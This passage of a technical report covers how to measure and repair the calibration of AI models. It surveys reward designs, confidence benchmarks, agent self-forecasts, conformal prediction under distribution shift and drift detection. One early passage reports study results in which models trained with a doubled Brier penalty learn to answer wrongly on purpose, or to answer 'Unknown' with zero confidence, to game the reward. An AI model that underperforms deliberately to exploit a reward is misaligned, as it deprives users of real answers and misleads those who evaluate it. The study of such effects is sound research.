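This reward can be built from the penalty for guessing. Tan and colleagues show that combining penalty quizzes across all thresholds up to the stated confidence *c* gives a reward under which honest reporting is a best strategy. If each threshold *t* has weight 2(1 − *t*), the total is 1 − (1 − *c*)² for a right answer and −*c*² for a wrong one, which is the reward with the Brier penalty.

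The size of the Brier penalty affects whether a model always gains by trying to answer correctly. For a model that honestly reports its chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is *p*², which always rises with *p*. With twice the penalty, it becomes *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below 50%. The model then does better by deliberately answering wrongly with a confidence near zero, for a reward of about zero. Tan and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a small model on reading questions with some of the source texts removed. Compared with a reward for correctness alone, the doubled penalty lowered accuracy from 63% to 53% on the easiest questions and from 21% to 10% on the hardest. With a Brier penalty and no reward for correctness, a model can be perfectly calibrated by answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence, and accuracy fell to nearly zero on every dataset.

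In Ma and colleagues' comparison, the combined reward cut ECE to 0.139, with an accuracy of 56.5%. They argue that accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model, because changes that make right answers more probable also tend to raise its confidence. Their method therefore trains the two parts of each response separately. It rewards the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness, and the tokens that state the confidence for being close to a target. The target mixes the result of that attempt with the success rate across eight attempts at the same problem. This method cut ECE to 0.128, with an accuracy of 60.8%, about the same as with ordinary reinforcement learning. When they kept the same targets but trained the parts together, accuracy was 57.3% and ECE was 0.258.

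Tan and colleagues object that this method scores confidence by its absolute distance from the target, which doesn't always favour honesty. If a model is right 60% of the time and can't tell which attempts will succeed, its stated confidence is on average 0.40 from the raw outcomes when it states 100%, and 0.48 when it states 60%. Mixing in the group's success rate reduces this incentive to exaggerate but does not remove it.

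A model also learns from rewards only about the confidence figures it tries. Wang and colleagues found that a model that rarely states low confidence gets little feedback on low figures. When they trained Qwen3-8B with the combined reward, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Ma and colleagues found better discrimination with the same model and reward, an AUROC of 0.753, so the evidence conflicts. Wang and colleagues' solution is to show the model examples with confidence figures from across the scale before reinforcement learning. This improved both calibration and discrimination with all five training methods they tried.

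All of these training experiments used small models, so they show what the rewards can do but not how well calibrated the leading commercial models are.

### Commercial models on hard questions

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 commercial models, all from before September 2026, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions were about moving objects, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter were precise calculations, and a third set asked for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model chose one of four answers and stated the probability that it was right, and went through the whole set three times.

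Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, but one person's score is weak evidence about people in general. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence.

Brier scores depend on accuracy as well as on confidence. A useful comparison is the score each participant would have had by attaching its own overall accuracy to every answer. For Claude Opus 4.6, which was right 76% of the time, that is 0.76 × 0.24, or 0.182. The difference between this figure and the actual score shows how much the varying confidence figures helped:

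| Participant | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with constant confidence | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.103 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.079 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.040 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.029 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.120 |

The top three have nearly the same Brier score, but for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score comes more from being right often, while the volunteer's comes more from knowing which answers were doubtful. Claude Opus 4.1 did worse than calibrated guessing, though its confidence figures still carried some information. The comparison favors the guesser, because outcomes are fairly predictable when three in four answers are wrong. The serious failure was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose confidence figures were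 so misleading that replacing them all with 55% would have cut its Brier score by a third.

On the unknowable questions, the better models usually gave 25% confidence but were right much more often than that. Perhaps the wrong options were less plausible than intended.

RadLE 2.0, a test of 200 radiology cases from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, shows a similar gap between accuracy and useful confidence. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the lab tested 16 models and a panel of radiologists. Both rated their confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". A right answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer with high confidence loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists got 988.7 of 2,000 possible points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, got 758.

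The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Pro, was nearly as accurate as the radiologists, so much of the gap in points comes from confident wrong answers. The lab found that several models would have scored much higher if they had abstained more often. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and models trained for medicine tried almost every case and were often wrong.

The scoring rule tests abstention better than it tests calibration. When a correct answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. If the gain and loss are equal at every confidence level, a model with more than 50% confidence does best by always reporting the highest level. It could therefore score well without distinguishing 60% confidence from 95%.

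The lab has announced a full paper on RadLE 2.0. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), the lab's own account of the first version, reports accuracy of 83% for radiologists, 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 45% for trainees. The newer results don't cover the latest models either, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both released successors to the models listed.

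### Agents that forecast their own success

An agent's confidence has to cover a whole sequence of actions, because a mistake at any step can make the result wrong. If the insurer lets an agent settle small claims, it needs to know whether the agent will look up the right policy, apply the right limit and pay the right person.

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks and asked them to rate their confidence after finishing each task. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve web browsing and files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 of its 50 airline tasks that earlier checks had found free of errors. A wrong answer key can distort measured calibration by making an agent that confidently solves a task look overconfident.

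Calibration was noticeably better in recent models, especially the Claude models, so users could trust their average confidence more. Discrimination, which is how well confidence scores separate failed tasks from successful ones, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

The agents also often succeeded on one run of a task and failed on another, even with identical instructions. Most models handled simulated tool failures well, but some did considerably worse when a request was reworded without changing its meaning, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". A success rate measured on one wording may therefore be wrong for customers who phrase their requests differently.

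Forecasts made before starting work are useful in another way, because they can help decide whether to give the task to a stronger model. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, published in October, collected such forecasts from three open-weight models on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. The forecasts were too high for every model on both benchmarks:

| Model | Actual success, TBLite | Forecast too high by | Actual success, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Forecast too high by |
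|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

On TBLite, the average forecast was about 86% for GLM-5.2 and 80% for Qwen3.5-9B (calculated by adding the gap to the success rate), though their actual success rates were 31 points apart. On one task, both models forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 then solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. GLM-5.2 is among the strongest open-weight models on these tasks, but the study included no closed commercial models.

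Training can improve these forecasts. Hathidara rewarded a small agent at each step according to how well its stated confidence matched the final result of the task. In a simulated household, the agent's ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering its success rate. It mostly learned to recognize which tasks it would fail, often at the first step. It had more difficulty telling successful and failed attempts at the same task apart. This kind of agent could help the insurer decide which claims not to give it, but it would be less reliable at warning that a normally easy claim was going wrong.

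A good AUROC can also be misleading. In tests on recorded attempts, Hathidara found that a predictor using only the step number and the length of the output scored between 0.79 and 0.86 across three environments. In two of them, it matched or beat the trained agent's confidence, so part of that confidence may have reflected only how far an attempt had gone. After Hathidara removed the effect of step number and length, the trained agent's confidence still scored between 0.63 and 0.81, while the untrained agent's scored roughly at chance.

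### When an outside predictor meets a new agent

A company can train a separate program to watch an agent's actions and predict the outcome, rather than asking the agent, and can then stop a run early once the result seems clear. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, September 2026) tested whether such a predictor stays calibrated on an agent it has not seen before. The data were 4,989 runs by ten models on 500 software repair tasks. Cao trained the predictor on runs by nine models, applied it to the tenth, and repeated this for each model. The predictor stopped a run when its calibrated confidence in success or failure reached 95%.

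Across all ten models, its predictions of success were on average only 2 percentage points too high. But for gpt-5-mini, it stopped 235 runs as successes with an average confidence of about 97%, and only 78% of them succeeded. Part of this gap was due to label shift, since gpt-5-mini's overall success rate differed from the other models'. Correcting for its true success rate, which nobody would know in advance, still left a gap of 14 points. Predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar but smaller error.

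Cao found no sign that such errors were widespread. When the same predictor scored two unseen agents, their corrected gaps typically differed by about 2 points for predictions of success and 4 for predictions of failure. The two large errors did not reappear on a second benchmark, but the predictor's confidence there never got high enough to stop a gpt-5-mini run as a success, so that case remains untested. A company that adds a new agent can't tell from the 2-point figure whether its agent will be an exception, so it needs completed runs by that agent with known outcomes.

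## What can be guaranteed about a changed environment without new labels?

A label is the known right answer to a case, such as an investigator's finding that a claim was fraudulent. Labels from a new environment cost money and arrive late, while unlabelled inputs are plentiful. The insurer can combine its unsettled new claims with its old labelled ones to get a guarantee about the new environment, but only if it assumes something about how the old and new claims are related.

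### The same claims, two error rates

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that some such assumption is unavoidable. Suppose someone knows the old inputs and outcomes perfectly and knows exactly which inputs now occur. They still can't determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the new data unless the assumptions leave only one possible relation P(y|x) between inputs and outcomes there. Anyone who knew that relation could also write down the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that classifier.

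Their example compares covariate shift with label shift using two bell curves, but simple counts show the same thing. Suppose the fraud model looks at one feature, whether the repair invoice matches the photographs, and flags every mismatch. Each column describes 1,000 claims:

| | Old claims | New claims under label shift | New claims under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch, fraudulent | 90 | 270 | 170 |
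| Mismatch, honest (wrongly flagged) | 90 | 70 | 170 |
| Match, fraudulent (missed) | 10 | 30 | 8 |
| Match, honest | 810 | 630 | 652 |
| Error rate | 10% | 10% | 17.8% |

In both new columns, 340 claims have a mismatch, which is all the insurer can observe. Under label shift, fraud has risen from 10% to 30% of claims, but 90% of fraudulent claims and 10% of honest ones still have a mismatch. Under covariate shift, half of all mismatches are still fraudulent. More unlabelled claims would only confirm the figure of 340. Without either assumption, the error rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

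Richer inputs can sometimes rule out label shift, because under label shift the new inputs must be a blend of the old fraudulent and honest claims. They can't rule out covariate shift, which is compatible with any new mix of familiar inputs. Garg and colleagues conclude that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. A method that is right under covariate shift gives the wrong answer under label shift, and vice versa.

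### Split conformal prediction

When conditions have not changed, a guarantee is easy to get. Split conformal prediction, which grew out of work by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, can build prediction sets around any trained model. A prediction set is a set of possible answers built to contain the true one with a chosen probability. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. Suppose a model assigns each insurance claim to one of ten causes of damage, such as collision, hail or vandalism, and the insurer wants 80% coverage.

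1. Take settled claims that the model did not train on, here nine.
2. Give each a score of one minus the probability that the model assigned to the true cause. A high score means that the model thought the true cause unlikely.
3. Sort the scores: 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60, 0.85.
4. Multiply the number of claims plus one by the desired coverage, and round up. This gives 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.60.
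5. For a new claim, include every cause whose score would be at most 0.60, which means every cause with a probability of at least 40%.

If the model gives a new claim 48% for hail and 42% for vandalism, the set contains both. If it gives 90% for collision, the set contains only collision.

The proof assumes that the ten claims are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, as when all ten are independent draws from the same distribution. The new claim's true cause also has a score, though nobody knows it yet. That score is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, so it has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight lowest, and in those cases the set contains the true cause. The proof doesn't require the model to be accurate or calibrated, although a poor model produces larger sets. Coverage of 95% requires at least 19 claims. With nine, it would need the tenth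 smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the set would have to include every cause.

This guarantee holds on average over cases. If 90% of claims concern cars and 10% concern tractors, overall coverage can be 80% with 85% coverage for cars and only 35% for tractors. The insurer can get a separate guarantee for tractors by calibrating on tractor claims alone, if it has enough of them, but it cannot get a separate guarantee for every possible input. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) cites proofs that, for numerical predictions, a method with such a guarantee under any distribution would need intervals of infinite average length.

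The guarantee also averages over the choice of old cases. Nine unusually easy claims produce a threshold too low for every later claim. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example with one old case and a target error rate of 50%. The error rate averages 50%, but it can be anywhere between 0 and 100% depending on which case was drawn.

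### Reweighting for a known kind of shift

Once conditions change, the old and new cases are no longer exchangeable. Tibshirani and colleagues showed that importance weighting can restore the guarantee under covariate shift. This method weights each old case by how common its features are in the new data divided by how common they were in the old data.

Suppose that the two highest of the nine scores, 0.60 and 0.85, came from tractor claims, and that tractor claims rise from 20% to 50% of all claims while nothing else changes. Each old tractor claim should then count four times as much as each old car claim, so the seven car claims have a total weight of 7 and the two tractor claims a total of 8. The new claim adds its own weight, with an infinite score because its true score is unknown. For a new car claim, the total is 16, and the threshold is the score at which the running total reaches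 80% of that, or 12.8. The running total is 7 after the car claims, 11 after the first tractor claim and 15 after the second, so the threshold rises from 0.60 to 0.85. For a new tractor claim, the total is 19, and 80% of it is 15.2. The old claims only add up to 15, so the set has to contain all ten causes.

Two tractor claims are too few, and a common formula for effective sample size measures the resulting loss of information. It divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 15²/39, or about 5.8, so the nine weighted claims carry about as much information as six equally weighted ones.

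In an experiment on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, Tibshirani and colleagues aimed for 90% coverage and picked test cases so that two of the five input features shifted. The prediction sets had 82.2% coverage without weights, 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated weights. They estimated the weights from the odds given by a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones. This needs no labels, but the experiment had only five input features. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, stress that the guarantee requires the weights to be known or closely approximated, which is much harder for claims with photographs and free text.

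For label shift, *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* weights each old case by how much more common its outcome has become. Because the new case's outcome is unknown, each candidate answer gets its own threshold. The guarantee is exact if the new outcome frequencies are known, but holds only in the limit of very large samples if they are estimated from unlabelled data. In a test on wine ratings, the estimated weights did slightly worse than the true ones. In *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift*, Choi (2026) simulated increasingly strong label shifts with a target coverage of 90%. Coverage dropped to 83.9% without weights and stayed at 90% with three weighted methods, though all three used the exact size of the shift.

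Label shift can also be handled without knowing the new frequencies, by setting a separate threshold for each outcome using old cases with that outcome. These thresholds remain valid because claims with a given outcome still look the same. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in a controlled test in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. The method requires enough old examples of every outcome.

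### A bound that needs only the size of the shift

Another kind of assumption limits the size of the shift without specifying its type. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give any event. A model error is an event, and so is a prediction set that misses the true answer. Therefore, if a method has an error rate of 10% on the old data and the distance to the new data is 0.05, its error rate on the new data is at most 15%.

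The bound is safe but often loose. In the table of 1,000 claims, the distance from the old claims to the new ones is 0.20 under label shift, so the bound allows an error rate of up to 30%, while the actual rate is 10%. Under covariate shift, the distance is 0.16, the bound is 26% and the actual rate is 17.8%.

A bigger problem is that the distance depends on inputs and outcomes together. The insurer can see from the inputs alone that mismatches rose from 18% to 34% of claims, so the distance is at least 0.16, but it could be much larger if the outcomes changed as well. Unlabelled data can therefore show that the distance is large but not that it is small, and the bound is useful only when the distance is known to be small.

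Even the distance between the inputs is hard to measure. In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos (2025) call total variation impractical to estimate from samples alone, and Mandap and colleagues warn that a small sample from the new environment cannot certify an upper limit without further assumptions. Complex inputs also contain many details irrelevant to the answer. A new camera could make almost every photograph distinguishable from the old ones, which would bring the distance close to 1 and make the bound uninformative, even if the model did as well as before.

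Barber and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing the model's errors instead of whole cases, so changes that don't affect the errors don't count. But computing the errors requires labels. Correia and Louizos found a partial substitute that works for classifiers. They can't compute the true answer's score without a label, but they can compute the score of every possible answer, and the true answer's score lies between the lowest and the highest. This gives a limit on the loss of coverage, averaged over all possible coverage targets, without using labels. They acknowledge that the limit may be fairly loose, and use it mainly to choose weights for the old cases.

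Barber and colleagues model gradual drift by letting each old case come from a slightly different distribution. If the cases are independent, the loss of coverage is at most twice the weighted average distance between the old cases' distributions and the new case's, so giving recent cases more weight helps. On Australian electricity data, the coverage of standard conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long period, while the weighted version stayed close to it. The weights have to be fixed in advance, based on an assumption about how the drift works. Adaptive conformal inference avoids this assumption by adjusting the prediction sets after each outcome, which requires new labels.

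### The price of assuming nothing

Without any of these assumptions, prediction sets can still be valid, but not useful. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) considers methods that use labelled old data and unlabelled new inputs, and that must reach their target coverage however the new inputs relate to their labels. If the target is 90%, the average set must, in the worst case, contain at least 90% of all possible answers. With ten possible causes of damage, that means an average of at least nine causes per claim.

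To see where the figure comes from, suppose the new claims look exactly as they do now, but the true cause of each is picked at random from the ten. A set of *k* causes then contains the true one with probability *k*/10, so 90% coverage takes nine causes on average. If nothing links the old data to the new, a method without new labels can't distinguish this imagined case from the real one, so it has to return equally large sets in both.

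Doula's own method therefore relies on paired recordings that link the old and new conditions. It is meant for cases such as a change of sensor, where engineers can record the same scenes with the old and new equipment without labelling them. A model learns from these pairs to translate old labelled images into the new format, and the translated images are used for calibration. Since the translation is imperfect, the method compares the classifier's uncertainty on translated and real images and enlarges the prediction sets if the classifier is less certain on the real ones. The guarantee assumes that this difference in uncertainty roughly tracks the difference in the scores the classifier gives the true answers.

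Han and colleagues ask how many new labels it takes to do better without such a link. They require the target coverage for every class separately, since good average coverage can hide repeated failures on a rare class. They construct two environments with identical inputs in which the same class needs different thresholds. To cover the class in both, a method without labels must return larger sets than necessary in one of them.

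With labels, the thresholds can be learned. Han and colleagues proved that the total number of labels needed to find the thresholds of *K* classes to within a tolerance ε grows in proportion to *K* log *K*/ε². Halving the tolerance quadruples that number, and going from 10 classes to 100 multiplies it by about 20.

Their procedure also needs a minimum number of labelled examples of each class. If a class has fewer, the procedure includes it in every set. For ten causes, 90% coverage of each, and 95% confidence that all ten thresholds are valid, the formula gives a minimum of 57 labelled claims per cause, or 570 in total. This is enough for a finite threshold, but a precise one takes more. If one cause accounts for 1% of claims, the insurer would have to investigate about 5,700 randomly chosen claims to find 57 examples.

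These results cover the worst case, and real shifts are usually less severe. In Han and colleagues' experiments on images and action recognition, thresholds for each class set on old data sometimes worked well after a shift and sometimes failed, and someone with only unlabelled data would not know which had happened.

### Estimating accuracy anyway

Many people want an estimate of accuracy even if nobody can guarantee it. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence on the new inputs, which is right only if the model is still calibrated there. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues proposed alongside their impossibility result, doesn't need calibrated confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old labelled cases below it equals the model's error rate on those cases. The share of new cases below the same threshold is then the estimated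 error rate. Suppose a model was wrong on 120 of 1,000 settled claims, and its 120 least confident answers were those below 0.62. If 200 of 1,000 new claims fall below 0.62, the estimated error rate is 20%. The 120 least confident answers don't have to be the 120 wrong ones, because only the totals have to match.

Garg and colleagues tested ATC on image and text classifiers under many shifts, after applying temperature scaling to all the models. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy. The middle method trains two models on the same data and estimates the error rate by how often they disagree.

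| Shift | Average confidence | Disagreement between two models | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC was the best of the three in every row, but its error ranged from under 1 point to over 18. It was worst on subtypes missing from the training data.

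ATC misses some shifts entirely. After a concept shift such as the court ruling on concealed damage, the model's confidence stays the same, so ATC's estimate does too, even though the true error rate changes. ATC can also miss a covariate shift. When the growing share of tractor claims lowered the accuracy of the 80% flags to 75%, every flag still had 80% confidence, so ATC's estimate would not have changed. Importance weighting detects the drop because it uses the vehicle type and not just the confidence.

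Recent work on such estimators describes the same weakness. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) warns that ATC can be substantially biased when a shift changes how confidence relates to error. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), such methods commonly assume that P(y|x) has not changed. That assumption fails if, for example, a software update starts recording repair costs in the wrong currency, because the same recorded amount then represents a different cost.

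A good estimate of overall accuracy can also hide a model's failure on a rare class. If 10% of claims are fraudulent, a model that calls every claim honest is 90% accurate and catches no fraud. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that networks trained on such unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, so adjusting confidence the same way for every class leaves large errors on the rare ones. Their tool, MOVAL, adjusts each class separately and combines several measures of confidence, so it can also estimate sensitivity, which for the insurer is the share of frauds the model catches.

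Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, on both medical and ordinary images, MOVAL had a lower estimation error than earlier methods, by 43% on real-world classification tasks and by more than half on tasks that outline objects in an image. The tests mainly covered changes in how images were acquired, such as a different scanner. This kind of shift is comparatively favourable because it changes the picture but not the patient's disease. MOVAL still sets its adjustments on old labelled data, and the result of Garg and colleagues applies to it as much as to ATC. An insurer that gets an estimate of 88% accuracy from either tool can't tell from its unlabelled claims whether the estimate is off by 1 point or by 18.

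## How can lost calibration be detected and repaired after deployment?

Suppose the insurer calibrates its fraud model on last year's settled claims and starts using it in January. The tractor claims arrive in March, the recession starts in June, and the court rules on concealed damage in September. After each change, the model's confidence may no longer match how often it is right. The insurer has to notice any mismatch, preferably before wrongly refusing many claims, and then correct it.

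### Alarms on inputs, confidence and outcomes

A drift alarm compares recent cases with those from a reference period. It can compare inputs (such as vehicle types and repair costs), the model's confidence figures, or outcomes (how often answers at each confidence level proved right).

| Shift | Input alarm | Confidence alarm | Outcome alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift (more tractor claims) | Detects it | Detects it only if the new mix changes the confidence figures | Detects it if the error rate changes |
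| Label shift (more fraud) | Detects it, because features typical of fraud become more common | Usually detects it, because more claims get high scores | Detects it |
| Concept shift (the court ruling) | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it |

The first two alarms need no labels, so they can go off within days. An outcome alarm takes longer because it needs labels from investigators, but it is the only one that measures calibration directly.

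Input alarms also go off when nothing is wrong. If the insurer starts to cover windscreens, and the model handles windscreen claims perfectly, the inputs change a lot but accuracy does not fall. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, measured how often this happens with two models that make predictions from tables of data, TabPFN and TabICL. They used 14 datasets with known shifts. In seven of them accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, which they counted as harmful. In the other seven it fell by less or even rose. Each alarm received batches of 128 unlabelled cases and had a threshold that gave false alarms on 5% of batches without a shift. These are averages over the seven datasets of each kind:

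| Alarm | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of inputs (MMD) | 94% | 83% |
| Model's highest class probability | 95% | 55% |
| CALD, with TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD, with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |

The input alarm went off almost constantly, so it caught nearly everything. On a dataset of adults' incomes, 12 of the 15 existing alarms went off on almost every batch, even though the shift raised accuracy by 9.4 points.

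Nguyen and colleagues propose CALD, which briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on the new batch while still getting a set of old labelled cases right. These two aims conflict when the new cases resemble the old ones, and the model gets worse on the old cases. They conflict less if the new cases are unfamiliar, so CALD raises an alarm when the retrained model does unusually well on the old cases. With TabPFN, CALD was no better than the simple confidence alarm. The researchers also set its learning rate for each dataset using known shifted data, which an insurer would not have, although a fixed rate worked about as well on average.

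Nguyen and colleagues show that no alarm of this type can perfectly separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. Accuracy falls only if more cases are of the kind the model gets wrong, but the alarm reacts to changes in any kind of case. Their tests leave out pure label shift and concept shift.

A shift can leave accuracy unchanged and still damage calibration. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, where the model flags every mismatch between invoice and photographs, the error rate stayed at 10% after label shift. But the share of flagged claims that were fraudulent rose from 50% to 79%, so a stated confidence of 50% would have become 29 points too low.

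### Testing after every claim

An outcome alarm needs a rule for deciding when a run of errors is more than bad luck. An ordinary statistical test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If the insurer runs one every week on that week's outcomes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Retesting all the accumulated outcomes after each new claim also makes a false alarm certain if the testing goes on long enough.

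The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the planned tests, so each of 52 weekly tests gets just under 0.1%. This controls false alarms but makes each test less sensitive, and the insurer has to fix the number of tests in advance.

A sequential test lets the insurer check the results after every outcome. The usual tool is a test martingale, a number that behaves like a gambler's capital in a fair game. Suppose the insurer wants to check that flags with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 after each wrong flag and by 0.875 after each right one. If the 80% is correct, the average factor is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1, so the expected capital stays at 1. The factors are the ratios 30%/20% and 70%/80%, which amount to a bet that the error rate has risen from 20% to 30%.

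Ville's inequality limits the chance that such a capital ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20. If the capital reached 20 more often than that, a gambler who always stopped there would finish with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. An insurer that raises the alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever getting a false alarm from this test, however often it checks.

If the error rate has risen to 30%, the logarithm of the capital grows by about 0.028 per flag on average, and the capital reaches 20 after roughly 106 flags. If the error rate has risen only to 22%, the capital shrinks in the long run with this bet. Even the best bet for that case would need about 2,500 flags to reach 20.

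The capital also shrinks while the model is well calibrated. After 1,000 flags without a shift, the bet on 30% would typically need about another 1,000 flags to detect a shift. The insurer can avoid this delay by dividing its starting capital into 24 parts and placing a new bet each month for two years. Each new bet then has to grow 480-fold, which takes about 220 flags.

Dividing the capital also helps when nobody knows how large the shift will be. *Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) spreads it over a continuous range of bets to limit how far an AI agent's total costs can exceed the forecast. The limit holds at all steps of a run simultaneously, but its proof assumes that large forecast errors are very rare, and Besanson concedes that real data don't support this. The insurer's test doesn't need the assumption because each flag is either right or wrong.

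Small shifts are hard to catch in experiments too. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that sort requests to a virtual assistant and answer only when confident. They simulated a concept shift by turning a fraction of the confident, correct answers into errors. Their monitor labelled 5% of traffic and checked two signals at 40 points with a Bonferroni correction. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a 2.5% shift in only 11.3% of runs, presumably 17 of 150.

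### Adaptive conformal inference

An alarm leaves the model's output as it was. Adaptive conformal inference corrects the output after every case. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start from split conformal prediction, which builds prediction sets using a threshold from old cases, and keep adjusting the error rate that they ask it for:

α<sub>t+1</sub> = α<sub>t</sub> + γ(α − err<sub>t</sub>)

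Here α is the target error rate, α<sub>t</sub> is the rate requested for case *t*, and γ is the step size. The term err<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the prediction set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the requested rate by 0.9 percentage points, which makes the next sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.1 points, so the changes cancel out when there are nine successes for every miss.

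The long-run error has a limit, which follows in four steps:

1. If α<sub>t</sub> drops below 0, the set contains every possible answer and cannot miss, so α<sub>t</sub> rises again. If it goes above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so α<sub>t</sub> falls. Each step is smaller than γ, so α<sub>t</sub> always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
2. Adding up the updates over *T* cases gives α<sub>T+1</sub> = α<sub>1</sub> + γ(*T*α − number of misses).
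3. Rearranging gives: share of misses − α = (α<sub>1</sub> − α<sub>T+1</sub>)/(*T*γ).
4. By step 1, the numerator on the right is at most max(α<sub>1</sub>, 1 − α<sub>1</sub>) + γ in size.

For 10,000 cases, with α<sub>1</sub> also at 10%, the limit is (0.9 + 0.01)/(10,000 × 0.01) = 0.0091, so the share of misses is within about 0.9 percentage points of 10%. Nearly all of this margin is below the target, meaning fewer misses. The share can be at most 0.11 points above the target, because excess misses push α<sub>T+1</sub> down and it can fall only from 0.10 to −0.01.

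The proof assumes nothing about the data or the model, not even that the model is accurate. It also guarantees little about individual cases. A rule that returned all ten causes of damage for nine of every ten claims and an empty set for the tenth would also have 90% coverage. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual one, because it holds only on average over the stream of cases.

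The average error rate can be correct even if many sets in a row miss. Suppose the requested error rate climbs to 50% during a spring of easy claims, and then a hailstorm brings difficult ones. The next 45 sets could all miss before the requested rate is back at 10%. As with split conformal prediction, the average can also be correct while coverage is poor for a small group, such as tractor owners.

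A larger step size shortens the periods of poor coverage but makes the prediction sets fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 to predict the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a target coverage of 90%. They show four stocks on which a fixed method clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae, whose volatility it did not cover in the 2008 financial crisis. Over two-year windows, the adaptive method's coverage on these four stocks varied no more than chance would explain, and it also performed well on the other eight.

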